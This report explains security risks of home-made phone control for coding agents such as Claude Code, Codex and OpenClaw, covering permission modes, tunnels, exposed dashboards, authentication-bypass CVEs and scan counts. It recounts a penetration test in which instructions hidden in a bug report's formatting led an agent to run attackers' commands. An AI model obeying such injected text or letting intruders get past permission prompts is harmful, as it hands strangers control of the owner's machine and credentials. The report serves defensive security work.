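# Security risks of do-it-yourself remote control setups for coding agents

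## How people control a coding agent from a phone

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming task. Two of the best known are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. More than four million people were using Codex every week when OpenAI published *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) in May. Both agents can run on a developer's own laptop, and many developers want to keep controlling them when away from the desk. Some use the remote features the agents' makers provide. Others build the connection themselves by giving the laptop a public web address, installing a phone app from an outside developer, or linking the agent to Telegram. A home-made connection is risky because the agent can run commands on the owner's computer for anyone who gets through.

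### What the agent can do and when it has to ask

When a developer starts Claude Code in a terminal, it runs under the developer's own account, and the operating system doesn't distinguish between the two. Unless something restricts it, any command it launches can read whatever the developer can, including source code, SSH keys, browser profiles, and the files where cloud tools store passwords. Much of the developer's software is also already signed in, so a command that publishes code or changes a live server may not need another password.

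A person works with a coding agent in a session, which is one running conversation together with its history, its open project and the permissions the user has granted so far. The main check on the agent is the permission prompt, a request for a person to approve an action, such as running a command, before it happens. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code user can approve an action once or allow it from then on. The agent may therefore stop far less often in a session that has been running all morning than in a new one. Anthropic also says that Claude Code itself, not the model, enforces the permission rules, and that instructions to the model don't change what those rules allow.

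How often a prompt appears depends on the mode. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six for Claude Code:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Manual | Reading files in the project folder, and a fixed set of read-only commands |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands (copy, move, delete) inside the project folder |
| Plan | Research into the project; edits wait until a person approves the plan |
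| Auto | Most actions, with a second model reviewing the riskier ones |
| Don't ask | What Manual mode runs freely, plus actions on a list made beforehand; the rest meets a refusal |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, including changes to the agent's own configuration |

In current versions, new sessions in the terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a second model blocks actions such as running freshly downloaded code and sending sensitive data to outside addresses. Anthropic says auto mode reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety. It also says bypass mode gives no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions and should be used only in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, where the agent cannot damage the host.

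OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls in Codex. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop for a person's approval. The sandbox, which the operating system enforces, limits what a command can access once it runs. By default, a command on a laptop has no network access and can write only inside the project folder and temporary directories. Setting the approval policy to "never" removes the prompts but keeps the sandbox. A single option, nicknamed "yolo", removes both, and OpenAI marks it as not recommended. Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands, but the user configures it separately from the permission mode.

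Prompt injection, the danger that Anthropic names in its warning, is text planted in material an agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. The material might be a web page, a bug report or a file in a downloaded project. A person's approval is a weaker defence against it than one would hope. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on two proprietary agent products, carried out in 2025 with their owners' cooperation. One product fixed bugs reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, and its developers held that anyone who gave the agent a bug report had consented to whatever it then did. The testers hid instructions in a report's formatting, where a human reader saw only blank space. The agent read the instructions, and the testers ended up running their own commands on the servers that hosted it. Users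 of that product approved a whole task at once, which is a much cruder check than approving each command, so the result does not carry over directly to Claude Code or Codex. It does suggest that a quick tap on a phone is a weak check when the person sees only part of what the agent has read.

### Why people want to reach it from elsewhere

People control coding agents from a phone mostly because they are tired of waiting at their desks. According to *Codex CLI Remote Control and Mobile Pairing* (2026), an agent stalls at the next approval when its user steps away. A long migration that runs overnight on a server has the same problem. This complaint also led to Happy, an unofficial phone client whose first version was built by four people on weekends. In *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, ex3ndr described starting a job at lunch, watching Claude Code work, and then having to stay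 at the desk to steer it.

Some pauses have nothing to do with security. OpenAI gives the example of a commuter whose agent has found two workable ways to restructure some code and needs the commuter to choose one. No permission mode removes a pause like that. Auto mode does not remove every approval either, since Claude Code resumes prompting after the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

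The other way to keep an agent from stopping so often is to reduce its permission prompts. In *My Agentic Coding Setup, July 2026*, Denicola (2026) wanted as few interruptions as possible, ideally with the agents in bypass mode, and so ran them in a disposable virtual machine on an always-on desktop at home. This setup made it possible to fix production bugs from a phone on a train. The virtual machine makes this approach defensible. If someone turns off the prompts on an ordinary laptop because nobody will be there to answer them, the remote connection leads straight to the laptop's shell, the program that takes typed commands.

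Permission prompts catch an agent's mistakes and some injected instructions, but they don't verify who is approving a command. In most phone setups, instructions and approvals travel over the same connection, so an intruder who controls that connection can request a command and then approve it.

### From the phone to the shell

Suppose the developer on the train types a request to run the tests and fix whatever fails. They type it into a client, the app or web page on the phone that displays the session, such as a terminal app, a browser, Telegram or the Claude app. The request then travels over a network path, which may include servers belonging to several companies. It arrives at a control server, the program on the user's computer that accepts instructions from elsewhere and passes them to the agent.

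The agent sends the request, with the relevant history and files, to the language model, which usually runs in a data centre. The model returns a proposed action, in this case a command that starts the tests. The agent checks the action against the current mode and rules. If the action needs approval, the prompt and the user's answer travel over the same path that carried the request from the phone. The operating system then runs the command under the user's account, and the agent sends the output to the model. The cycle repeats until the tests pass or someone stops the process.

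Of the six parts in this chain (phone, client, network path, control server, agent and operating system), the control server is mainly responsible for checking who sent an instruction. The agent receives text, and the operating system receives a command from an account that is allowed to run it, so the sender must be checked before the instruction reaches them. OpenClaw, a popular assistant, makes this division explicit. Its control server, called the gateway, handles routing, authentication and sessions and is separate from the model, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains.

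A control server is safer if it listens only on the loopback address (localhost), which a computer uses to reach itself and which other machines cannot reach directly. OpenClaw's gateway does this by default, according to documentation from early 2026. To control the agent from a phone, the user therefore needs a workaround such as a tunnel, a reverse proxy or a relay. A tunnel is a connection that the user's computer opens outward so that other devices can reach a service on it. A reverse proxy is a server that receives outside requests and passes them to a program behind it. A relay is a server that the phone and computer both connect to, and it passes messages between them. With a tunnel, or a reverse proxy on the same machine as the control server, the last hop starts on the user's own computer, so a remote request can look local to the control server.

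### Four home-made arrangements

The oldest method uses no special software for agents. SSH is the standard way to open an encrypted command line on another computer, and *How to Run Claude Code from Your Phone* (Lehman, 2026) describes using it with Termius, a terminal app for phones. The user turns on remote login on a Mac, then adds tmux, which keeps a terminal running after the phone locks or loses its signal. Lehman calls exposing SSH to the public internet "a terrible idea" and puts the connection inside a private network, where only the user's enrolled devices can find the Mac. Lehman works for Twingate, which sells such networks, but the advice is sound without the product; Denicola does much the same with Tailscale, a competitor. The SSH server acts as the control server and provides a complete terminal, so anyone who can open the app on the phone can control the computer, whether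 or not they use the agent.

With a web interface, the phone needs only a browser. OpenClaw's Control UI, for example, is a dashboard for chat, configuration and sessions that the gateway serves from the user's own machine. To reach it remotely, some users run a tunnel service such as ngrok, which gives the local page a public internet address. Anyone can open that address, so whatever login the dashboard has becomes the only barrier. OpenClaw's documentation recommends SSH and private networks for remote access. By default, Anthropic's reviewing model blocks Claude Code from opening a tunnel that would make a local service public.

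Unofficial clients, which are mobile, web or desktop interfaces made by someone other than the agent's maker, try to spare the user any network configuration. They also put another supplier's program between the user and the agent. Happy, which has more than 23,000 stars on GitHub, consists of a phone and web app, a wrapper for the computer and a relay server. The user starts the wrapper in place of Claude Code or Codex. When the phone takes over, the wrapper restarts the session in remote mode, and pressing a key at the computer returns control there. Happy alerts the phone when the agent needs permission. Its makers promise end-to-end encryption, in which only the user's own devices hold the keys and the relay cannot read the messages. Sesh's *Remote control for every coding agent* advertises the same kind of service for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI together, with approvals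 from an Apple Watch.

A chat bridge is software that turns messages in an app such as Telegram or WhatsApp into instructions for an agent, so the user doesn't need to add anything new to the phone. OpenClaw is the leading example. Its gateway connects to the user's WhatsApp account as a linked device, as WhatsApp's web version does. The chat company's servers then relay messages between the phone and the computer. Access to the chat account therefore gives access to the computer, which few people had in mind when they chose the account's security settings.

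### The makers' own remote features

Anthropic introduced Remote Control for Claude Code in late February 2026 as a research preview for subscribers to its Max plan (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Remote Control feature brings Claude Code to mobile devices*). The plan cost $100 to $200 a month (VentureBeat, *Anthropic just released a mobile version of Claude Code*). OpenAI followed on 14 May with Codex in the ChatGPT phone app. Both products run the agent on the user's machine and send messages through the company's servers. By October, users could reach Codex on a home computer from a terminal, over SSH or through the ChatGPT apps, though some of the commands were still experimental (Müller, 2026, *Using a local Codex App Server from ChatGPT and the terminal*). Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has a remote control feature in its iPhone app that is on by default for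 everyone except Enterprise customers.

These features have removed some of the reasons to build one's own setup. In March, Lehman preferred SSH because Remote Control could continue a session but not start one. In August, GadgetBond's *Claude Code now starts from your phone* (2026) reported that it could start one too. Anthropic's *Claude Code on mobile* also lists an official chat bridge, Channels, for Telegram, Discord and iMessage. But according to Anthropic's *Remote Control*, the feature is unavailable to people who pay for the model by API key or reach it through another cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock. Each maker's app also works only with that maker's agent, so it is of little use to people who run agents from several makers.

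### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source assistant that users run on their own computer or server and talk to through chat apps. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 as Warelay. It became Clawdbot at the start of January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January, so warnings from that winter about "Clawdbot" or "Moltbot" concern the same program. The non-profit OpenClaw Foundation now develops it.

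People use OpenClaw for plenty besides programming, but it belongs here with Claude Code and Codex because a single installation can both receive messages from outside and run shell commands. The project describes it as a gateway between chat apps and AI coding agents, and it can carry out coding tasks. In its main session, its tools run directly on the host computer unless the user sets up a sandbox, according to the OpenClaw README, which also advises treating incoming messages as untrusted input. OpenClaw is also the most studied case. Several of the flaws that researchers have found in it have a CVE, a publicly numbered entry in the common catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Evidence of that quality is much scarcer for the smaller clients and bridges.

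### What an attacker would want

Source code is an obvious target for attackers, and changing it is more valuable to them than reading it. One aim Eykholt and colleagues set for their test was a patch that does no visible harm in its own project but creates a vulnerability in other projects that use the code. That would be a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they install or update. Owners of remote setups can also be victims of this kind of attack, because somebody else can update the wrapper, phone client or OpenClaw plugin they use.

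Credentials are small and easy to copy. They include passwords, SSH keys and, most importantly, access tokens, which are strings that grant access to whoever holds them. An attacker who connects just long enough to copy a token can use it until it expires or the owner cancels it. If the control server has its own token, an attacker who steals it can reconnect later as the owner.

Unlike a stolen file, a hijacked session lets an attacker give instructions in ordinary English and leave the agent to work out the technical steps. The agent already has the project's context from the session history, its tools are signed in, and the user may already have approved the commands the attacker would want to run.

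Remote code execution is an outsider's ability to run commands of their choice on someone else's computer. With a coding agent, it can result from any weakness that lets an outsider send instructions and approve or bypass the permission prompts. The damage can spread beyond that computer. When Eykholt and colleagues obtained a shell on the servers behind the bug-fixing agent, they found that it could also reach storage holding copies of other customers' repositories. A developer's laptop poses a similar risk because it is connected to a home or company network and stores logins to other people's systems.

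## Tunnels, open ports and agents visible on the internet

A control server that listens only on the loopback address cannot be reached from the internet, even by its owner. The usual ways of letting the owner's phone connect also let other machines connect, and how many depends on setup details that are easy to miss.

### How a private service becomes public

A program that accepts network connections listens on an address and a port, a number that identifies a service on the computer. A laptop has a loopback address, an address on the home Wi-Fi, and perhaps one on a private network such as Tailscale.

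The quickest way to let a phone connect is to set the server to listen on every address the computer has. At home, the phone can then connect over Wi-Fi, but so can any other device on the network, such as a guest's laptop or an infected television. Most of the internet still can't, because a home router normally blocks unsolicited incoming connections. A rented cloud server often has its own public address and no router in front of it, so the same setting exposes the control server to the internet unless a firewall blocks the port.

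Some people do this by accident. JFrog's *Giving OpenClaw The Keys to Your Kingdom?*, a post by a company that sells software security tools, describes users who never review their configuration and end up with an agent that anyone on the internet can reach without a password. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper proposing a way to classify agents, names misconfigured Docker setups and cloud hosting as common causes, along with deliberate choice. Docker runs a program in a container, an isolated environment with its own loopback address. A gateway that listens only on that address is unreachable even from the computer that hosts the container, so the user makes it listen on all the container's addresses and asks Docker to publish the port. By default, Docker publishes it on all the host's addresses.

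Forwarding a port on the router has a similar result for a machine at home. The household shares one public address, and a forwarding rule makes the router pass every connection that arrives on a certain port to one computer, without checking who is connecting. The rule stays in place until somebody deletes it, so a port forwarded for a weekend experiment may still be open a year later.

A tunnel needs no change to the router. The user starts a small program on the laptop, which connects outward to the tunnel company, and the router allows this just as it allows web browsing. The company assigns the laptop a public web address. When a visitor opens that address, the company's servers send the request through the existing connection to the tunnel program, which passes it to the control server over loopback. The control server's settings still show a service that listens only to its own computer.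 This arrangement is common among people who control agents remotely. MathWorks' *Giving All Your Claudes the Keys to Everything* describes using Tailscale Funnel, a public tunnel, to control a MacBook from an iPhone.

A reverse proxy does the same forwarding on a server that the user runs. People often install one to encrypt web traffic with HTTPS or to put several services behind one address. It can also require a login before forwarding anything, but only if someone sets that up.

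### What the tunnel checks and what it leaves open

A tunnel company usually checks the identity of the person who opens a tunnel, because it has to know whose laptop is at the other end. With an ordinary public tunnel, checking the people who visit the address is left to the user. Cloudflare Tunnel carries the traffic, and a separate product, Access, puts a login page in front of it. *Hiding Your OpenClaw Agent* (2026), a blog post that compares ways of reaching OpenClaw, treats the pair as one option, but someone who sets up only Tunnel gets a public address without that login page. Tailscale's Serve feature shares a service with devices on the user's private network, while its Funnel feature shares it with everybody. OpenClaw's built-in configuration audit reports a finding when Funnel is on.

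HTTPS assures visitors that they have reached the right server and that nobody on the way can read the traffic, but it doesn't identify the visitors to the server. OpenClaw's documentation page *Trusted proxy* therefore warns users not to delegate authentication to a proxy that only handles encryption or spreads traffic between machines. The encryption also may not run all the way from phone to laptop. *Hiding Your OpenClaw Agent* points out that with Cloudflare's arrangement, every prompt and response passes through Cloudflare's servers.

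A tunnel address is a poor substitute for a password, even if it contains a long random string, as many do. A site needs a certificate to offer HTTPS, and the authorities that issue certificates record them in public certificate transparency logs. If a tunnel has its own certificate, its name therefore appears in a public log soon after the tunnel starts. Services that use one shared certificate for all their customers avoid this leak. Addresses also end up in browser histories, chat previews and server logs, which aren't designed to keep them secret. And the server can't use the address to tell visitors apart, so the owner can't block one of them without changing the address for everyone.

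In February 2026, the security-rating company SecurityScorecard used these traces to search for OpenClaw installations. It matched the icons on their pages and the names in their certificates, and checked certificate transparency logs, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE report*, an outside analysis of the work. The search linked 416 domain names to exposed installations.

Moving the service to an unusual port does not hide it. In one search in early February, the security firm Hunt.io found about 17,500 OpenClaw panels, only 47 percent of them on the program's default port (*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, 2026).

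### When a local connection isn't the owner

Software that runs on a personal computer has long trusted loopback connections, on the assumption that anyone who can start a connection from the computer can already use it, so a password adds little. This assumption was never fully safe, since a web page open in the owner's browser can sometimes start local connections too. It fails completely when a tunnel or reverse proxy runs on the same machine, because the last hop of every request then starts on loopback. If the control server checks only that hop, every remote visitor appears to be a local user.

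OpenClaw had this problem in January 2026, when it was still called Clawdbot. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly (2026) described it in *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*, a fix that the project adopted on 26 January. A gateway behind a common proxy such as nginx or Caddy treated all outside connections as local unless the owner had listed the proxy in the gateway's settings, which could let visitors bypass authentication. The gateway could also automatically approve a new device for pairing. Since a paired device can log in with its own token, one visit might have been enough to gain lasting access.

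The fix relies on a header, a line of text that proxies usually add to a web request to record the original visitor's address. If a request carries this header and comes from a proxy the owner hasn't listed, the gateway no longer treats it as local. If the owner has also turned authentication off, the gateway refuses the connection. The fixed version would still treat requests as local if they came through a plain forwarder that doesn't add the header.

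O'Reilly's change also added a warning to OpenClaw's configuration audit, which appears when the gateway listens only on loopback, has its web dashboard on, and lists no proxies. This is otherwise the safest ordinary configuration. The listening address doesn't show whether the gateway is behind a proxy, so the audit has to warn everyone who uses this configuration.

MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, recorded that on 25 January a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces on the public internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications from the configuration file. By typing requests into the chat, the researcher also got the agent to use its skills and gained root access, the highest level of control, inside the container where the agent ran. With the interface open, the researcher needed no further software flaw.

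Fixing the assumption about local connections in one place did not remove it everywhere. OpenClaw has an optional plugin for BlueBubbles, a program that connects it to Apple's iMessage. The plugin receives new messages through a webhook, a web address where another program sends events. The owner can protect the webhook with a password, but the plugin accepted any request from loopback without it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) lists Tailscale Serve and Funnel, Cloudflare Tunnel, ngrok and nginx as services that typically connect to the gateway over loopback, so a stranger who could reach the public address could insert messages. Version 2026.2.12 removed the exception. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22457*, the flaw affected only people who had installed the plugin and exposed its webhook through a proxy.

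Reading the visitor's address from a header is risky if outsiders can influence that header. OSV's *GHSA-2rgf-hm63-5qph* describes a version of OpenClaw that took the address from a part of the header that an outsider could influence in some proxy arrangements. This could affect the limit on login attempts and whether a visitor was treated as local. Version 2026.2.21 fixed the flaw. A month later, forged forwarding headers could again make outsiders pass as local, this time in the authentication for a feature called canvas, according to VulnCheck's *OpenClaw XFF Loopback Spoofing Bypass in Canvas Authentication and Rate Limiter*. Version 2026.3.22 fixed that. A later flaw affected the mode where a proxy handles the login and reports the user's identity to the gateway. The gateway accepted such reports from programs on its own machine even if they were not the proxy. Since version 2026.5.18,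 it rejects them unless the owner explicitly allows a proxy on the same computer, as SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* explains.

The documentation from May 2026 reverses the old rule. OpenClaw no longer treats a loopback request as a direct local connection if it shows signs of forwarding. Owners who let a proxy handle the login must still make it the only route to the gateway and ensure that it overwrites any identity headers a visitor supplies. They can list the users to admit, but an empty list admits everyone who can log in at the proxy, which could be almost anybody if the proxy accepts accounts from a large public login service.

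### CVE-2026-32045: an identity accepted in the wrong place

Trusting the network can also go wrong when it identifies the user as well as where a connection comes from. Tailscale links each device on a private network to a user. When its Serve feature passes a web request to a local program, it can add headers that identify that user. OpenClaw can be set to accept this identity in place of a token, so people on their own private network can open the dashboard without typing anything.

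The project intended this only for the dashboard's websocket login. A websocket is a connection that a browser keeps open to a server, and the dashboard uses one to talk to the gateway. The gateway also answers ordinary web requests at addresses called HTTP routes, which were supposed to require a token or password. In versions before 2026.2.21, these routes accepted the Tailscale headers too. According to OSV's *GHSA-hff7-ccv5-52f8* (2026), turning on the Tailscale option could mean that a token or password the owner had set for those routes was no longer required. The fix added a switch to the authentication code that is off by default and turned on only for the websocket login.

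An attacker had to be on a network that the setup already trusted, but a private network can include a colleague's laptop or a stolen phone. According to the advisory, the flaw did not affect the recommended setup, in which the gateway stays on loopback, Tailscale provides remote access, and tokenless login applies only to the dashboard. The owner of an affected version probably could not have met the last condition without turning tokenless login off, because the software itself applied it more widely.

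Assessors disagreed about how serious the vulnerability was. GCVE's *CVE-2026-32045* (2026) gives scores out of ten of 5.9 from the security company VulnCheck and 9.1 from the US National Vulnerability Database. VulnCheck judged the attack difficult and its effect limited to reading data, while the database's assessment rated the attack as easy and assumed that an attacker could also change data. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation as of 23 March, according to the same record.

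### How many control panels scanners have found

Companies such as Censys connect to addresses across the public internet and record which services respond. OpenClaw's dashboard is easy to recognise, so its spread is unusually well documented. The first release with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys saw two exposed panels six days later. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 by 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier.

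SecurityScorecard published its own results on 9 February. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 28,663 addresses in 76 countries. HEAL Security, reposting an account of the same research, gives 42,900 addresses in 82 countries. A news story from the same day is headlined *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | What they counted | Result |
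| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 January | Censys, reported by Pogorelec | Control panels | 2 |
| 31 January | Censys | Panels with a known page title | 21,639 |
| 3 February (published) | Hunt.io, in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Panels with a known page title | about 17,500 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard, reported by SiliconANGLE | Distinct internet addresses | 28,663 |
| February | SecurityScorecard, reported by HEAL Security | Distinct internet addresses | 42,900 |
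| 7 April | Censys, reported by Pogorelec | Control panels | 85,478 |

The latest figure is lower. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reported in October that Censys had found more than 54,000 OpenClaw panels, apparently in July. The two totals don't show why the number fell, but some owners may have closed their panels or moved them behind a tunnel since April, and others may have lost interest in the program.

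The February counts disagree partly because events moved quickly and partly because they counted different things. In a list of what "exposed instance" has meant, Penligent's *The headline is about infrastructure, not autonomy* notes that one address can host several panels and one panel can move between addresses, so a count of addresses is not a count of installations. SecurityScorecard also put its results on a live dashboard that updates every 15 minutes, according to its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. Two journalists could therefore quote different figures from it on the same day and both be correct.

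Counts also depend on how a scan recognises a panel. Censys and Hunt.io searched for the page's title, and the program had changed its name twice in the last days of January. Searching by icon or certificate finds a somewhat different set of machines. Censys's own totals also differ between reports. For all AI software on the public internet, Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) gave more than 294,000 addresses, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. The final report put the July figure at 267,915 and the October figure at 164,088. Both reports show growth of a little over 60 percent, so the trend is more dependable than either set of totals. These totals cover 44 products, most of which have nothing to do with coding agents. The workflow tool n8n alone accounts for 113,926 of the 267,915 addresses.

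Larger counts are more doubtful. *ASTELD* repeats a report of more than 500,000 internet-facing OpenClaw installations in late March, but describes the method only as "live checks". Censys found about a sixth as many shortly afterwards.

### What the counts leave out

Censys noted in January that most of the panels it could reach still required a token before showing anything. A scanner that finds one of these panels has only found a login page. Later accounts have often dropped this distinction between reachable and unprotected panels. The University of Hong Kong's alert *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable* described more than 900 gateways as "unauthenticated". ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities*, an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, credits JFrog with finding that 93.4 percent of reachable installations had a critical authentication bypass, but the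 JFrog post it names does not contain that number.

Hunt.io described all 17,500 panels it found as vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, a flaw that OpenClaw had fixed days earlier, but it identified the panels by page title and didn't test them. It also said that anyone who reached the server could download stored credentials. GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), instead describes an attack through a link that the owner opens, which worked even against gateways that listened only on loopback. If the advisory is right, a panel's visibility on the internet was a poor guide to whether the flaw endangered it.

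SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 installations as open to remote code execution. SiliconANGLE reports this figure and also says that 63 percent of deployments were exploitable, but 12,812 is only 45 percent of the 28,663 addresses in the same report, so the 63 percent must be a share of a different total. The *SecurityScorecard STRIKE report* shows that 78 percent of the panels still displayed one of the program's two earlier names, so many of their owners were probably running software without the January fixes. Sabin, reporting on the October figures, is more cautious and says that the findings do not establish whether the deployments are open to exploitation.

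A count of only the servers that let strangers in would be more informative. Censys made one in May for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data. It found 12,520 that required no credentials, on 8,758 addresses, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026). The totals above don't include a similar count for OpenClaw panels.

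The scans also miss the tunnels that many phone users rely on. Censys noted that many OpenClaw owners were reportedly using Cloudflare Tunnel and that nobody had authoritative figures for them. A scan of IP addresses is unlikely to find a laptop behind a tunnel, because the tunnel company's servers answer at those addresses and forward only requests that include the right hostname. When Hunt.io looked up 2,500 of the addresses it had found, 98.6 percent belonged to hosting and cloud companies, and only 20 were on the networks of ordinary internet providers. The published counts therefore mostly cover rented servers and give little indication of how many developers have opened tunnels to their own computers.

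Sources disagree about whether OpenClaw's defaults are to blame. SecurityScorecard attributed much of the exposure to unsafe defaults and said that OpenClaw listens on all network addresses out of the box. Censys says the default is local only, and the code in O'Reilly's January fix defaults to loopback when the owner has chosen nothing. *Network Security*, an unofficial guide to the program, partly reconciles these accounts by saying that the gateway uses loopback by default and listens on all addresses only as a last resort. The concentration on rented servers is easier to explain if owners changed the setting, or followed installation instructions that changed it, than if the default exposed them without their knowledge.

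### Who comes looking

Researchers find out who probes a service by running a honeypot, a decoy that records its visitors. The SANS Internet Storm Center collects reports from a network of honeypots, and its daily podcast covered scans for exposed Anthropic models on 3 February (SANS Internet Storm Center, *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, February 3rd, 2026*, 2026). On 10 March, a honeypot run by Guy Bruneau began receiving requests for files in which Claude Code, OpenClaw and other AI tools keep settings and credentials. Bruneau had counted 52 such requests by 13 April (*Scanning for AI Models*, 2026). All appeared to come from one source, which had been probing the honeypot for other web services since January.

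Those requests targeted private files rather than a control server's login. They would succeed only where somebody had published a folder of such files by mistake, for example by pointing a simple web server and a tunnel at their home directory. The visitor wanted the credentials and didn't need to operate the agent.

A decoy OpenClaw dashboard drew even less attention. *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026) recorded 14 probes from eight sources on 27 May. Other daily reports from the same project list five probes on 18 May and six on 15 June. All the probes were generic, and no visitor tried a username or password. The decoy ran on Cloudflare's shared servers, which require visitors to request a site by name, so these visitors had found or guessed the names, a small example of how unlisted addresses can be discovered.

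A few quiet days on one decoy can't rule out more capable attackers, who may recognise a decoy and leave it alone. In *Clawdbot (Moltbot)*, an early post for the security firm Intruder, Marr reported compromised installations at several cloud providers. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breach activity, but this doesn't establish that OpenClaw was the way in, and because cloud addresses are reassigned, the activity may involve a previous customer. The honeypot results support only the claim that automated visitors reach a public control server whether or not anyone has advertised it, and that most of them try only what takes little effort. The owner's security then depends almost entirely on whether the login keeps them out.

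## Control servers that accept commands from strangers

In late 2025 and early 2026, researchers found several control servers that didn't properly check who was sending them commands. Some had no login, and others had one that outsiders could bypass. A few accepted commands from any web page the owner visited, even if the server listened only on the loopback address and no tunnel was running.

### Servers without a login

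OpenCode is an open-source coding agent made of two programs, a terminal interface and a server that does the work. They communicate over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use, so other programs, such as a code editor or a web interface, can also connect to the server. According to the *Server* page of OpenCode's documentation, a connected program can read files, send messages to the agent, run shell commands and answer permission prompts. An intruder who reaches the server therefore doesn't need to trick the model into doing these things.

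Before version 1.0.216, OpenCode started this server automatically and required no password. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22812 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, any program on the same computer could use the server to run shell commands with the user's privileges. Any website could do the same because the server gave browsers overly broad permissions. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026) rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10.

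A malicious program already running under the owner's account gains little from such a server, because it can run commands anyway. The server is more useful to a program in another account on a shared machine, or in a sandbox that restricts file access but not local connections. Malicious websites gain the most, because they normally can't run commands on a visitor's computer. For the attack to work, the visitor only had to open the page while OpenCode was running.

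The CVE record lists version 1.0.216 as the fix. According to the researcher who disclosed the flaw, OpenCode kept starting the server by default until version 1.1.10, and even then the server had no login when a user turned it on. Both accounts can be true if 1.0.216 blocked attacks through websites but not through local programs. The record doesn't distinguish between the two, so someone who read it and updated to 1.0.216 could easily have believed that the server now had a login.

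OpenCode's server can now require a password, but only if the user sets one. The option seems to date from January 2026, because a code change that the GitHub user LeonMueller-OneAndOnly (2026) proposed on the 17th deals with programs that failed to send the password. By default, the standalone server listens on loopback and allows no additional websites to use it. The documentation still describes the terminal interface as starting its own server, so "off by default" may mean only that this server no longer accepts network connections.

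The old problem comes back if a user makes the server listen on every address so that a phone can connect but doesn't set a password. Even with a password, some local programs can get in. OpenChamber, a separate interface for OpenCode, can connect to a shared background service by reading its address and password from a file that OpenCode keeps. A malicious program running under the owner's account can read the same file, though a website can't.

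A smaller project, claude-hovercraft, had a similar flaw. Its function for running Claude Code inserted text from the visitor into a system command without checking it. The server required no login, so anyone who could reach it could run their own commands. Peter Girnus, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, reported the flaw on 6 October 2025. On 25 February, 142 days later, Zero Day Initiative published public advisory ZDI-26-124, *claude-hovercraft executeClaudeCode Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). The advisory lists no fixed version and notes only that the project's repository is gone.

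Removing a repository stops new users from downloading the program there, but it doesn't change the copies people already run. Those users have no update to install, and nothing on their computers warns them. Their only safe course is to stop using the program, which they won't know to do unless they hear about the advisory.

### A login that outsiders could forge

Claude Code UI, also called Cloud CLI, is an unofficial desktop and phone interface for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor's command-line agent and Gemini CLI. It had a login, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-31975* (2026) describes three flaws that together let an outsider without an account run commands on any installation with the default configuration. The severity score is 9.8.

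The weakness in Claude Code UI began with how it recognised users who had already logged in. After a login, the server gives the browser a token that identifies the user and includes a signature computed from a secret. When the browser later sends the token back, the server recomputes the signature and accepts the token if the two signatures match. This is secure only if nobody else knows the secret. Claude Code UI came with a default secret in its public source code, so an outsider could sign a token for an installation whose owner had never changed the secret.

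The server could still have rejected a forged token by looking up the user in its database, but the function that authenticated websocket connections skipped this lookup. A correctly signed token therefore passed even if the user it named didn't exist. The default secret was probably the more serious mistake, because a forger who guessed a real user's name or number might have passed the lookup anyway.

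The last flaw, a command injection, was in the part of the server that opens a shell for the interface. That code built a command from text sent by the client and didn't prevent the text from containing further commands. GitLab calls this the root cause of the remote code execution. The injection let the attacker bypass the agent and its permission prompts. But fixing only the injection would not have made the program safe, because an intruder who got past the login would still have controlled a client for an agent that runs commands.

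Version 1.25.0 fixed the chain. An earlier release had fixed two other command injections, which required a login. In one, the program built a shell command from the name and email address that a user had entered for git, the version-control tool. It neutralised only one of the characters that have a special meaning to the shell, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-31861* (2026) explains. OSV's *CVE-2026-31862* (2026) describes the same mistake in other git functions, which inserted file names, branch names and commit messages into commands.

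Version 1.24.0 fixed both injections but left the forgeable login in place. Only a logged-in user can exploit them, and in most installations that is the owner, who can already run commands through the agent. The injections matter more if several people share an installation, or if somebody steals a login and wants to avoid the permission prompts. The OSV flaw has the higher severity, 9.1 against 8.8, although its score assumes an attacker with more privileges. The assessors judged that its damage could spread beyond the program itself, and that judgement probably explains the gap more than any difference between the flaws does.

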